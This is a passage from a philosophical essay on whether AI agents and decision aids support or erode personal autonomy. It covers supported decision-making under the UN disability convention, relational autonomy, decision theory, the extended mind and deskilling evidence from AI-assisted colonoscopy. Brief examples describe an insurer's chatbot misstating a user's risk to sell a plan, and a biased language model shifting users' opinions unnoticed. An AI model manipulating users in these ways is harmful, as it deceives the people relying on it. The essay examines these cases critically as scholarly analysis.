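People have long depended on others for this kind of help. A financial adviser can retire, raise her fees or sell the practice along with its client files. She may also recommend whatever pays her the most commission, and few clients would notice. Sharp and colleagues note that societies already tolerate large differences in who can afford good legal and financial advice.

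Relying on human professionals is less worrying in two respects. Many have legal duties to their clients and can lose their licences for breaching those duties, while a subscriber to an AI agent may be protected only by the terms of service. And an adviser who changes how she works affects only her own clients, who can go to other advisers, whereas an AI provider can change the agents of millions of people overnight.

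However, dependence on people can be more personal and more humiliating than dependence on a company. Qizilbash quotes a passage from Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism*, which says that someone who desperately needs help from particular people will put up with petty interference from them and do whatever it takes to placate them. An AI agent could spare the woman in Sen's second case some of this. If it ordered her shopping and booked accessible taxis, she would no longer have to keep her volunteers happy to leave the house. She would depend on a company instead, but unlike with the volunteers, she could have a contract and perhaps a competitor to switch to.

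## Supported decision-making: can a machine take the place of a human supporter?

The woman in Sen's example needs help to leave her house, but she decides for herself where to go. Other people need help deciding. Suppose Marek, who is thirty and has an intellectual disability, wants to move out of his parents' house and share a flat with a friend. He finds the tenancy agreement hard to read and can't easily tell whether his income will cover the rent. In many countries a court could appoint a guardian to make the decision for him. Alternatively, his sister could go through the agreement with him, add up the bills and let him decide. Her help would be an example of supported decision-making, in which a person gets help with a decision but makes it himself.

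A program can also explain a contract in simple words and add up bills. If it could do everything else Marek's sister does, it could make him more autonomous without his delegating anything. Whether it could depends on what a human supporter contributes. Relational theories of autonomy, according to which autonomy depends on or partly consists in a person's social relations, address this question most fully.

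### Article 12 and the move away from guardianship

Article 12 of the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives people with disabilities the same legal capacity as everyone else, in every area of life. Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and to exercise them, for example by signing a lease. States must give people access to the support they may need to exercise it, and must protect them from abuse, conflicts of interest and undue influence.

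The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention, interprets this strictly in its *General comment No. 1* (2014). Many legal systems remove someone's legal capacity because of a diagnosis, because a decision seems likely to turn out badly, or because the person can't understand or weigh the relevant information. The committee rejects all these grounds. It distinguishes legal capacity, which everyone has, from mental capacity, a person's skill in making decisions, which varies with circumstances. In its view, poor decision-making skills justify offering support but never taking away the right to decide.

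Supporters must therefore follow the person's will and preferences, even if they think something else would be better for him. If nobody can find out what he wants despite serious efforts, they must go by the best interpretation of his will and preferences. He can refuse support or end it at any time, and outsiders must be able to challenge a supporter who ignores his wishes. Protection from undue influence must respect "the right to take risks and make mistakes". If Marek's sister thinks the flat is a bad idea, she can tell him so, but she can't hide the agreement from him.

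Not everyone accepts this reading. The commentary *Article 12 CRPD* (2018) explains that the negotiators could not agree on whether to ban guardianship, so the text does not address it. Eight states, including Canada, Australia and Norway, declared when they ratified the convention that they understood it to permit some form of substitute decision-making. As of 2018, no state had abolished substitute decision-making entirely. *Help Me to Decide*, a study of people with intellectual disabilities, notes that researchers have not sufficiently explored what supported decision-making achieves in community settings. The case for supported decision-making therefore rests more on people's rights than on evidence that they decide better with support.

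### Support, substitution and delegation

During the negotiations, an alliance of disability organisations said that support "ranges from zero to 100 per cent". The chair asked whether 100 per cent support was simply substitute decision-making. The alliance's representative replied that they did not want to legitimise guardianship, and that a need for 100 per cent support would fall to 99 per cent, then 98, and so on.

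This is a poor answer for someone like S, the young woman in a persistent vegetative state, because her need for support will not fall, and interpreting her will is very close to substituted judgement. It is a good answer for Marek, who may need less explanation next year if his sister explains each bill as it arrives. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities says that support should aim, among other things, to build people's confidence and skills so that they can manage with less support if they wish.

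Delegation differs from both guardianship and support. A court gives a guardian authority over Marek, perhaps against his will. Nadia gave her savings agent its authority herself and can take it back. If Marek asked his sister to choose a flat for him, he would be delegating too, and he has as much right to do that as Nadia does. So Article 12 gives no reason to object to Nadia's arrangement, but it doesn't help the argument for delegation either. On the committee's reading, Marek keeps the right to decide even if his sister would decide better, and her greater skill is a reason for her to help him.

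Support can turn into delegation without anyone noticing. Marek's sister might read twenty listings and show him two. He picks one, but she has already made most of the choice. Software that filters listings does the same, but faster. Marek keeps more control over the decision if he can see what the filter removed and change its settings.

### How autonomy depends on other people

Relational theories grew out of feminist criticism of the idea that an autonomous person is self-sufficient. Relational theorists kept the ideal of autonomy but argued that nobody achieves it alone.

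Diana Meyers describes autonomy as a competency, a set of skills that people develop with others' help. Catriona Mackenzie's chapter in Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds's *Vulnerability* (2013) lists such skills, including understanding information, questioning social norms, knowing one's own feelings, cooperating with others and imagining different ways to live. Meyers observed that women raised mainly to care for others learn to depend on others for approval and direction, as Khader (2020) notes in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*. Similarly, if Marek's parents have always chosen his clothes and meals, he has had little practice at choosing, and his difficulty with the flat may come from that as well as from his disability.

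Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, who edited the collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000), distinguish two ways in which autonomy can depend on relations. In causal dependence, other people help to produce and maintain the abilities that autonomy requires, as teachers help to produce literacy. Someone who has learned to read is still literate when alone. In constitutive dependence, certain relations are part of what autonomy is, as having a spouse is part of being married. Marina Oshana gives an example of two women who have come to endorse being submissive housewives through the same psychological process. One could leave, but the other's society gives her no way out. Oshana considers the first woman more autonomous, even though their minds are alike.

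If relations matter to autonomy only for the skills they produce, anything that produces the same skills will do, and a program might teach Marek to budget as well as his sister could. But if some relations are part of autonomy itself, the program would have to be capable of having those relations with him.

Mackenzie later argued, in a chapter of Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), that autonomy has three dimensions:

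- **Self-determination** is having the freedom and opportunities to make important choices and carry them out. Marek lacks it if no landlord will accept him.
- **Self-governance** is having the skills to make such choices, and making them in line with one's own values and sense of who one is. It covers the competence and authenticity conditions.
- **Self-authorisation** is regarding oneself as entitled to run one's own life. It involves being ready to answer for one's reasons, having certain attitudes towards oneself, and having other people's recognition.

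The dimensions affect one another, but a person can do well on one and badly on another. Marek might have enough money, a willing landlord and a good grasp of the agreement, but still say "whatever you think" when anyone asks what he wants, because nobody has ever treated his answer as final. Explaining the agreement again would not help him. It is hard to describe what he lacks using accounts that define autonomy as reasoning or efficacy.

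Joel Anderson and Axel Honneth connect this sense of authority to three attitudes. Self-respect is seeing oneself as having the same standing as others to make decisions and answer for them. Self-trust is confidence in one's feelings and judgement, and self-esteem is the sense that what one does is worthwhile. They argue that people need recognition from others to keep these attitudes. Equal legal rights sustain self-respect, love and friendship sustain self-trust, and belonging to a community that values one's contribution sustains self-esteem. Mackenzie gives the example of a man whose boss and colleagues constantly abuse him because of his race. Unless he is extraordinarily resilient, he will find it very hard to keep these attitudes at work.

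Joel Anderson writes in *Scaffolded autonomy* (2013) that "our autonomy requires scaffolding", meaning social structures that make up for people's limited rationality, willpower and self-understanding. If he and Honneth are right, guardianship can harm people even when the guardian chooses well, because it signals to them and everyone around them that their own answers don't count.

### Joining relational autonomy to capabilities

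Mackenzie developed her view of support partly in reply to the legal theorist Martha Fineman. Fineman argues that everyone is vulnerable, and that politicians use talk of autonomy to excuse the state from helping. Mackenzie agrees with both claims, but thinks the state should respond by helping people become autonomous. Otherwise, it may protect them in ways that leave them powerless.

Mackenzie uses the capability approach to explain what the state owes people. Besides skills and recognition, people need real opportunities and the ability to use the resources they have. A housing allowance is a resource, but Marek has the capability to live independently only if he can find a flat and keep it. Mackenzie draws on Elizabeth Anderson's theory of democratic equality, which holds that a state must secure the capabilities people need to function as equal citizens. Relational theories add that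 people develop and exercise these capabilities through their relations with others. On this combined view, providing supporters is a matter of justice rather than charity.

The combined view also partly supports the argument for delegation, because Nadia's opportunity to retire at sixty counts towards her self-determination. But her agent could weaken her self-authorisation if she came to feel that her money was no longer her business.

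Mackenzie warns that help can make people more vulnerable. She calls vulnerability "pathogenic" when it comes from injustice or abuse, or from a harmful attempt to help. One of her examples is Ali, an asylum seeker in a detention centre. The country where he sought protection has put him at risk of mental illness. A housing office could do something similar on a smaller scale by giving Marek a budgeting program that reported his spending to officials. Mackenzie objects to measures that put one group under surveillance, treat its members as incompetent and don't consult them. The program could do all three, even if it gave excellent advice.

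### Khader's objection

Serene Khader argues that some relational theories of autonomy could justify paternalism towards oppressed people. She criticizes theories, like Oshana's, that treat good social conditions as part of autonomy itself. She does not object to the claim that good conditions help people become autonomous.

Respect for autonomy is the usual reason for not forcing people to do things for their own good. If autonomy partly consists in living under fair conditions, oppressed people have less of it by definition, so this reason protects them less than it protects the privileged. Coercion might even make oppressed people more autonomous, if it gave them better opportunities. Khader shows that this is a practical worry by quoting a book on autonomy in plural societies, whose editors report that some people infer from relational theories that women's "illiberal" choices do not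 deserve respect.

Khader imagines Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour, who straightens her hair, wears expensive clothes and tries to seem agreeable because her colleagues and clients might otherwise think her incompetent or hostile. Lydia may be making the best of bad options, and she knows better than a reformer who might want to stop her for the sake of her autonomy what she would lose. A theory that discounts her choices also discounts this knowledge.

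Khader considers several replies. Oshana says that the theory doesn't harm anyone, because oppressive conditions, not the theory, reduce people's autonomy. Khader answers that philosophers can choose between reasonable definitions and should consider how people will use them. Stoljar says that oppressed people need the freedom to reject oppressive norms, but that nobody has to force them to use it. Khader answers that coercion is sometimes the best way to create an opportunity. Compulsory vaccination, for example, gives people the opportunity to avoid rubella.

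Mackenzie replies that a state can use her three dimensions of autonomy to identify what someone lacks and provide it without overriding that person's will. She adds that people's rationality, not their autonomy, entitles them to freedom from coercion. Khader objects that Mackenzie still has to explain why a person's self-governance should take priority over new opportunities. The obvious explanation is that self-governance is the core of autonomy, but that makes it unclear why opportunities should count as part of autonomy.

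Khader also describes a girl who was kept out of an advanced maths class by sexism and ends up in it only because she got the room number wrong. Khader thinks theories like Mackenzie's imply, absurdly, that the girl is exercising her autonomy by taking the class. Mackenzie could plausibly answer that the girl has gained an opportunity without governing herself. But a defender of delegation who accepts that answer couldn't treat every opportunity an AI creates as an exercise of its user's autonomy.

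Khader is right that theories of this kind need a separate limit on coercion. At least as the committee reads it, Article 12 provides one by making a person's right to decide independent of how autonomous she is. This lets us say that unfair conditions make Lydia less autonomous without implying that anyone else may decide for her. The drawback is that we can no longer use degrees of autonomy to explain why coercion is wrong. This seems acceptable, since most people think that good and poor decision-makers have the same right to choose a flat.

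A right to refuse support would matter if a council assigned AI supporters to people with no close family. Officials who believed that such people lacked the relations that autonomy requires could otherwise treat a refusal as a symptom of that lack.

### Choosing health insurance

Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024), in *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, argue that machines can support relational autonomy and use decision theory to show how. In their example, a woman choosing health insurance for the next ten years can buy a premium plan, buy a basic plan or go without. She thinks she has a 20% chance of health problems, and she gives each outcome a payoff, a number for how good it would be for her.

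| Choice | Health problems (20%) | No health problems (80%) | Expected value | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium plan | 6 | 3 | 3.6 | 3 |
| Basic plan | 4 | 5 | 4.8 | 4 |
| No insurance | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 |

To find an option's expected value, we multiply each payoff by its probability and add the results. For no insurance, this is (0.2 × 0) + (0.8 × 10) = 8. That is the highest of the three, so someone who maximises expected value would go without insurance. A very cautious person might instead use the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst payoff is highest. She would buy the basic plan, because its worst payoff is 4.

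The woman may have misjudged her risk, so suppose its true value is *p*. The expected values are then 3 + 3*p* for the premium plan, 5 − *p* for the basic plan and 10 − 10*p* for no insurance. Going without insurance has the highest expected value when *p* is below 7/13, or about 54%, and the premium plan has the highest when *p* is above that. The basic plan never has the highest expected value, so if these are her payoffs and she maximises expected value, no information about her health could give her a reason to buy it.

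The best choice for her could change if her payoffs or her attitude to risk changed. Suppose she thinks about being ill without insurance and realises she dreads it much more than she had assumed, so its payoff is −20 rather than 0. The expected value of going without insurance falls from 8 to 4, and the basic plan now has the higher expected value, at 4.8. A program that estimated her medical risk perfectly but still used a payoff of 0 would wrongly recommend going without.

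### Which numbers a machine can supply

A machine can reasonably supply the probabilities. The woman has no special authority on how often people like her fall ill, and people are generally bad at judging small risks. Kempt and colleagues suggest that graphics and interactive tools could help her understand the figures. They also think designers and human oversight can deal with algorithmic bias, although they admit there is little conclusive evidence about it.

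Naraghi, Nierling and Wölfel point out in *Enabling Dilemma of AI for Disabled Individuals* that AI can remove barriers for disabled people but can also perpetuate discrimination against them. A program trained on records that included few tenants like Marek might overestimate his risk of falling behind on the rent. Probabilities can also be used to manipulate people. An insurer that wanted to sell the premium plan could leave the woman's payoffs unchanged and have its chatbot tell her that her risk was 60%.

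The payoffs have to come from her, because no medical database can show how much she would resent paying for a premium plan she never used. A machine can still help, because people make mistakes about their own payoffs as well. They tend to give too much weight to money they must spend now and too little to their health several years from now. A program could flag this and let her change her numbers. If it changed them for her, using a profile of similar customers, she would no longer be the one deciding. Kempt and colleagues see this as a danger of automating decisions.

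Her attitude to risk must also be her own, whether it enters through the decision rule or through her payoffs. Kempt and colleagues treat the choice between expected value and maximin as an expression of that attitude. Many decision theorists would say that her payoffs should already reflect her dislike of risk, so a cautious rule would count it twice. The requirement is easy to overlook, because a program that ranks plans by expected value applies a rule she did not choose, and she may not know there are others.

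Kempt and colleagues count help as support when it helps a person to construct and complete the table, but not when it removes options she had or uses incentives to change her payoffs. This test is useful, but it assumes that good information and good questions are enough for her to work out her payoffs. Many people also need to talk to someone they trust.

### Scaffolding informed consent

Wilkinson and Levy (2024), in *Scaffolding informed consent*, argue that people often can't work out what their values require without other people. In the usual model of informed consent, a doctor provides unbiased information and the patient then decides, free from outside influence. Wilkinson and Levy think this model can cut patients off from the people who normally help them think.

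Wilkinson and Levy point out that people share mental work all the time. In a couple, one partner may remember the birthdays and the other the bills. Most people believe they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. The psychologist Frank Keil suggests that they are relying on knowledge in other people's heads. Wilkinson and Levy think values work similarly. Someone can be committed to equality with only a vague idea of what it requires, and she fills in the details by watching and talking to people whose values she shares. On their view, these people become part of her thinking process rather than just giving her advice.

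They apply this to a standard example in medical ethics, a recently divorced 43-year-old woman with breast cancer. Her doctor explains the treatments, then asks whether she has found it helpful to talk to anyone about big decisions. If she says she decides alone, the doctor might ask whether she consults anyone about smaller matters, and encourage her to do the same now. The doctor also asks what kind of help she wants. She might want only the facts, a recommendation, or help working out her priorities, or she might ask the doctor to decide. She is free to reject any of these suggestions.

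A common test for undue influence asks whether the patient would have made the same decision without it. Wilkinson and Levy reject this test because talking to a friend may change her mind and still bring her closer to what she values. They want doctors to protect patients only from undesired influence, but admit that doctors rarely know a patient well enough to tell which influence is undesired. This is a serious problem in practice because a domineering husband and a helpful one may both sit beside her and do most of the talking. The UN committee's list of warning signs, which includes fear, threats and deception, would at least give the doctor something to look for.

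Wilkinson and Levy suggest that large language models could help patients find information and deliberate. The woman with cancer could ask a model the same question as often as she liked, at any hour, and discuss the answers with a friend later. A model could also describe how other patients had weighed a longer life against the side effects of treatment.

It is less clear that she should rely on a model to work out what her values require. Wilkinson and Levy say that autonomy requires deferring to people who share our values and respect us enough to listen. They also say that people constantly look for signs that others are competent and mean well. Those signs are less useful with a language model, whose output can be fluent and friendly even when it is wrong. Her friend's advice is easier to judge, because she has seen how the friend lives and how the friend's earlier advice turned out.

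### Recognition and answerability

Human supporters can also fail. Kempt and colleagues describe a young pregnant woman in a very conservative community who is inclined to have an abortion. She can't talk to her family or most of her friends about it because she fears they would reject her. A chatbot could help her think about what she wants, plan her finances and find a clinic. The example shows persuasively that a machine can sometimes support a person's autonomy better than the people around her do.

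Even so, Kempt and colleagues conclude that we should not automate our relations. They argue partly that a machine does not understand its user as an individual and only matches what she types with patterns in its data. This is a weak reason to prefer a human supporter. A program that had years of Marek's messages might predict his wishes better than a social worker who met him last week, and the gap could grow as the software improved. Their stronger reasons are that a machine has no interests of its own and no genuine agency, and that we can't blame it for its mistakes.

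These limits affect whether a machine can give recognition. When Marek's sister accepts his decision to move, he learns that someone who worries about him, and who could have argued or refused to help, regards the decision as his. He learns nothing like this from a program that accepts all his instructions. Its designers could make it object sometimes, but the objections would reflect their policy. The program's encouragement might still make him more confident, which is a gain if recognition matters only because of the attitudes it produces. But if recognition is part of autonomy, Marek also needs landlords and banks to treat him as the person who decides, and his confidence does not guarantee that they will.

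A program could help Marek get that recognition, for instance by turning what he says into a formal letter that the landlord has to answer. It could also reduce that recognition if the landlord found the program easier to deal with and stopped talking to him.

For Paul Benson and Andrea Westlund, being disposed to answer to others for one's reasons is central to autonomy. A program can help with this by asking Marek why he prefers this flat, or what he would do if his friend moved out. On Khader's reading of Westlund, autonomy requires only the disposition to answer, not an actual questioner, so practising with a machine might be enough to develop that disposition. But Marek owes the program no answer and can close it, whereas his friend is entitled to one because the friend may have to pay the whole rent if Marek leaves.

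A supporter must also be accountable. Marek could confront his sister if she misled him about the rent, and the committee's rules would let other people challenge what she did. If a program misled him, he would need to hold responsible either its developer or the council that supplied it. He could do this only if he or someone else noticed the mistake, which would be difficult if he relied on the program to check the figures.

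Marek could still use a program to do much of the work, such as reading the agreement aloud, explaining the difficult clauses and showing what he would have left each month after paying the rent. His sister could then ask him what he thought of it, tell him what worried her and go with him to sign. If he had no sister, the program would be much better than nothing. But the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities says that states must help isolated people find support, and a council might be tempted to meet this duty with a cheap program instead of paying for a human advocate. Marek would then have good explanations of the agreement, but nobody to go with him if the landlord refused to take him seriously.

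## Implants and decision aids: what happens to the user's own abilities

The philosopher Michael Lynch imagines a society in which people have neuromedia, something like a smartphone connected directly to their brains. They can get the answer to a question just by thinking of it. After several generations, an environmental disaster destroys the communication network the implants depend on, and nobody can look anything up. Lynch compares this to a sighted person going blind. He also suggests that heavy reliance on neuromedia might weaken people's ability to find things out in slower ways.

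While the network is running, neuromedia users can answer more questions than anyone alive today, which looks like a gain in autonomy on a capability account. But they come to need neuromedia more, whereas Marek's sister explained his bills partly so that he would need less help next year. Since the users' ability disappears along with the network, one could conclude that it was never theirs.

### Use it or lose it

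An obvious moral of Lynch's story is that mental abilities weaken without use, as muscles do. Some everyday evidence for this comes from Roger McKinlay, a former president of the Royal Institute of Navigation, whom Carter (2017) cites in *Intellectual autonomy, epistemic dependence and cognitive enhancement*. McKinlay reports that in simulators, drivers used to satellite navigation were more likely than map users to pass the same place twice without noticing. As these drivers' sense of direction gets worse, they depend on the device more.

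In *Brainpower*, however, Carter doubts that this gives people a general reason to avoid relying on technology. In ancient Rome, where books were scarce, some people trained themselves to memorise whole books of poetry and recite them for payment. From the late 1880s until about the early 1970s, many office workers learned to use the comptometer, a mechanical calculator that required fast mental arithmetic in time with the keys. Both skills have almost vanished, and it is hard to see how anyone is worse off.

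Carter also reverses Lynch's story by imagining a virus that makes everyone's memories fade after a few days. People with good digital diaries would cope far better than people who had always relied on their own memories. So a person can end up helpless either because she has lost an ability or because she never learned to use outside help well. Alzheimer's disease affects individuals in much the same way as the imagined virus.

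### Levy's two questions

In *Outsourcing Without Fear?*, Neil Levy suggests protecting general-purpose capacities, which are useful in most situations, and outsourcing the rest. His reason is that nobody can predict what people would need after a catastrophe. On this view, an implant that translated Sanskrit would do no harm. Even an implant for calculus might be acceptable if its user maintained her mathematical ability by doing other mathematics herself.

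Levy then questions whether general-purpose capacities would save anyone. If today's networks failed for a long time, people would lose food, water and electricity as well as their calculators. Nineteenth-century explorers died in places where local people lived well. The Franklin expedition starved in an area that the Netsilik considered rich in resources, and some members of the Burke and Wills expedition died because they did not know how to prepare the nardoo plant for eating. They lacked knowledge that many people had built up over generations, and general intelligence could not replace it. Levy concludes that it makes more sense to build spare capacity into networks than to try to live without them. For Nadia, this might mean having a second agent or a human adviser who could take over managing her savings.

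But Levy also distinguishes two questions: which capacities people need to flourish, and which capacities it is important for beings like us to develop, whether or not we need them to flourish. Perhaps people are autonomous only if they keep certain abilities that are no longer useful. Levy does not settle this, and points out that Lynch's story bears only on the first question.

To address the second, we can suppose that the network never fails. A woman's implant works out which job she should take, whom she should marry and how she should vote, and it is always right by her own values. She follows its conclusions without weighing the reasons for them. She has no practical need to reason about her life, but on any account that treats critical reflection as part of autonomy, she still lacks something. Few people would say the same if she had lost only her ability to do mental arithmetic.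 Spare capacity protects her against a power cut but does not remedy this loss.

The loss may be less serious the more reasoning she still does. Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, treat autonomy in forming beliefs as a matter of degree. Its typical features include working things out for oneself and trusting others with good reason, so a person who relies on AI might do badly on the first and well on the second.

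### The extended mind

The conclusion that neuromedia's abilities never belonged to its users assumes that a person's mind stops at her skull. Andy Clark and David Chalmers rejected that assumption in 1998. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and is therefore part of his mind. Under their parity principle, a process that we would count as thinking if it happened in the head also counts as thinking when it happens outside. For the notebook to count as part of his mind, Otto must always have it with him, consult it easily and trust it, and he must have endorsed the information in the past.

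The extended mind thesis could help a defender of delegation answer the objection that only the AI's ability has grown, because if the device is part of the user, its ability is also the user's.

The reply suits some devices much better than others. Neil Harbisson, who sees only in shades of grey, has a device attached to his skull that turns colours into sounds. He has used it for so long that he regards it as part of his body. Nadia bought her savings agent to avoid thinking about trades, so at most she behaves like a better investor without having become one. In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) place tools on a continuum from external systems only loosely connected to the user to processes that the brain has taken over completely, so that the tool is no longer needed. A tool near the latter end might teach Nadia to stay calm in a crash and then become redundant.

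A device that extends someone's thinking may not extend her agency. On this view, Otto's memory can include his notebook, but only Otto is the agent. An agent has to experience herself as the source of her actions and understand what she intends, and only the human part of the system can do either. Chalmers himself holds that consciousness does not extend into notebooks, because Otto has to perceive what he has written before it can guide his actions. Supporters of this view add that if Otto committed a crime and remembered it only by reading his notebook, we would punish Otto alone.

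The crime example proves little, since we do not punish a criminal's memory separately from the criminal either. A better argument is that before a device becomes part of someone's thinking, only the human being can choose to adopt it. Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza, who defend extended agency, say that a fully integrated device threatens a person's autonomy no more than her own brain does, but they accept that she must first consciously adopt it.

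So a device can add to what a person is able to do without sharing in her agency. This is reassuring for someone who uses neuromedia to look up facts before deciding, but less so for Nadia, whose AI agent also makes the decisions. The extended mind thesis also makes dependence on a provider more worrying. Some of its supporters think that deliberately damaging a fully integrated device should count as assault. By the same reasoning, a company that changed how neuromedia worked would be altering its customers' minds.

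### Carter's test for self-direction

Carter's 2017 paper asks when a person who depends heavily on technology still directs her own thinking. It uses a thought experiment by Keith Lehrer about Mr Truetemp, who has a thermometer in his head without knowing it. The device gives him true beliefs about the temperature, but he has no idea where they come from. Most philosophers deny that he knows the temperature. Carter's explanation is that the thermometer is not properly integrated with the rest of his thinking. Drawing on Clark and Duncan Pritchard, Carter gives three conditions for integration:

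- The device is as readily available to the person as her own memory or senses.
- She normally accepts its output without checking it.
- She has good grounds for considering it reliable, which Carter calls cognitive ownership.

Lynch's neuromedia users fail the third condition. Unlike Truetemp, they know about their implants, but they have lost every other way of finding things out. They can check neuromedia only by consulting neuromedia, which is like relying on a law's own text to prove that the law is valid. They therefore lack self-direction even before the disaster.

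Carter then imagines "enlightened" users who keep up other ways of learning and use them to check their implants. They may rely on neuromedia just as heavily, but they can tell when it goes wrong, so they still direct their own thinking. The same standard applies to ordinary software. Someone looking for things to do in a new town may pick one of five suggestions in an app and believe the choice reflects her own preferences. She can take ownership of the choice only if she understands how the menu influences it.

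The second and third conditions are compatible, because a person can trust her eyes by default and still notice when fog makes them unreliable. It may be harder to stay alert with a device that is almost always right. Carter does not ask for much technical knowledge, though. For intellectual autonomy, it may be enough to appreciate that a device is reliable and know roughly what it is reliable at. Nadia could meet this standard by comparing her agent's results with those of an index fund. But Carter's test concerns beliefs, and the agent mostly acts without giving her any. Passing the test would entitle her to believe that the agent trades well, but it would not make the agent's decisions hers.

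Carter later added a condition about how a person came to hold a belief. As Tweedt explains in *Autonomous knowledge*, a review of Carter's 2022 book of the same name, a belief is not autonomous if the person acquired it in a way that bypassed her own abilities and left her unable to give it up easily. If Ann reads that Tiro was Cicero's scribe, and scientists brainwash Beth into believing the same thing, only Ann knows it. Agreeing to an implant does not solve this problem, but someone who has had years to calibrate the implant and learn when it misfires can have know-how through it.

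Tweedt objects that being able to give up a belief is a poor safeguard. Scientists could rebuild Truetemp's whole mind without his permission and still design it to drop beliefs when he met strong evidence against them. This is a fair criticism of Carter's definition, but it does not affect the point about practice. Nadia's consent to her agent may preserve her autonomy, as Prunkl holds, but it does not give her the agent's skill.

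Carter and Levy have since published an open-access book together, *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others*, which came out on 13 October 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *Epistemic Autonomy* project page. They argue that the kind of intellectual autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people, tools and technology. They reject the ideal, associated with Descartes, of a thinker who acquires knowledge alone. In their view, people manage their beliefs and attention through collaboration, trust and the influence of others.

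If they are right, Nadia's dependence on her agent is not in itself a reason to object to it. But even if autonomy requires some dependence, it does not follow that more dependence brings more autonomy. The kind of dependence also matters, and relying on others for facts seems less troubling than relying on them for values.

### What happened to the endoscopists

Some of the most direct evidence on whether AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy. Doctors called endoscopists use a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can point out possible growths on the screen during the examination.

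Doctors often find adenomas in more patients when they use AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 685 patients, in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients examined with AI and 40.4% of those examined without it. In a Danish trial with 795 patients, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, the figures were 59.1% and 46.6%. These trials measure what doctors and software achieve together, so they don't show what happens to the doctors' own skill.

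A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared doctors' unassisted colonoscopies before and after they began using AI routinely. According to Sánchez, their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But a comparison of two periods cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes, such as differences in patients or workload. Sánchez treats findings from designs like this as signals to investigate further.

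*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study in Norway, which followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. The study measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which correlates with the adenoma detection rate.

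| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it but made no significant difference to the experienced ones. After its removal, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. The inexperienced doctors' 36.3% mostly reflects four of the seven, who had found polyps more often from the start, because the other three did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. When Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, the apparent lasting gain almost disappeared.

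This study provides better evidence than the Polish one because the researchers planned the phases in advance and followed the same doctors through all of them. But it doesn't prove that AI leaves skill intact. It had no control group of doctors who never used AI. The inexperienced doctors took about two years to complete the phases, and the expected improvement from practice could have hidden a loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall to about 23% or a rise to about 31%. Most of the 13 doctors had used AI for only about a hundred procedures, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of using it for a whole career. To measure that effect, researchers would need to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a long time, then test both groups without it.

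A person can also have an excellent tool and gain almost nothing from it. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, and this was a single trial. Still, it shows that an AI's ability does not automatically pass to the person using it. Letting GPT-4 decide, as a defender of delegation might recommend, could well have produced better diagnoses, but it would not have improved the doctors' own diagnostic ability.

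### Autonomy within a skilled domain

*Autonomy by Design* (Stefan Buijsman, Sarah Carter and Juan Pablo Bermúdez, 2025) applies the distinction between competence and authenticity to work of this kind. It focuses on domain-specific autonomy, a person's ability to govern her actions within an area of skill. An endoscopist could lose some of this autonomy at work and remain as autonomous as ever at home. The first component of domain-specific autonomy is skilled competence, the ability to make informed judgements in the domain. The second is authentic value-formation, the ability to develop values and preferences there that are one's own.

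AI can weaken competence immediately, because people often cannot tell when it is wrong. A radiologist learns to recognise when an MRI scan is going badly, for example because the patient has stopped holding their breath. AI systems rarely give such clear signs of failure, so users may trust them too much or too little. Competence can also decline over time. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which auditors who had worked mainly with support software performed audit tasks less well than equally experienced colleagues. In another study, students gave good feedback on one another's work with an AI tool but did noticeably worse when the researchers took it away. The students may never have acquired the skill, rather than having lost it.

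Changes in values are harder to notice. In an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and others, people wrote about whether social media was good for society with help from a language model biased towards one side. Both their writing and the opinions they gave afterwards tended to follow the model's bias. Only 10% noticed the bias when it agreed with what they already thought, compared with 30% when it did not. Buijsman and colleagues infer that many small shifts could give someone values she would reject if she knew where they came from. The experiment shows that one session can influence opinions, but it does not show that such influences build up over years.

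They propose several remedies:

- **Warnings of failure.** Software can alert the user when a case is unlike the data it was trained on. It can also point out facts that an AI has ignored. NarxCare, which estimates whether patients asking for opioids may be addicted, can count painkillers that someone bought for a pet.
- **Independent roles.** People are bad at supervising a system that does their whole job. In a Swedish breast-screening study, one radiologist and an AI each read the scans separately, and patients had further tests if either found something suspicious. This detected more cancers than the usual two radiologists, and the remaining radiologist still practised the entire task.
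- **Training.** People can regularly do the work without AI, as pilots practise flying without automation. This is especially important for beginners.
- **Positive friction.** An interface can slow people down at points where they should reflect on what they value. Systems can also adapt to a user's values so that she does not drift towards theirs.

Independent roles have the best support, though the second radiologist in the Swedish arrangement gets no practice. Buijsman and colleagues admit that nobody has yet tested whether training can make up for missing signs of failure, and that the evidence on friction is limited. Good design is also not enough if users are afraid to disagree with the software. Doctors who prescribe more opioids than NarxCare recommends risk losing their licences, so they may follow a recommendation even when they know it is wrong.

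### When a joint gain is also a personal gain

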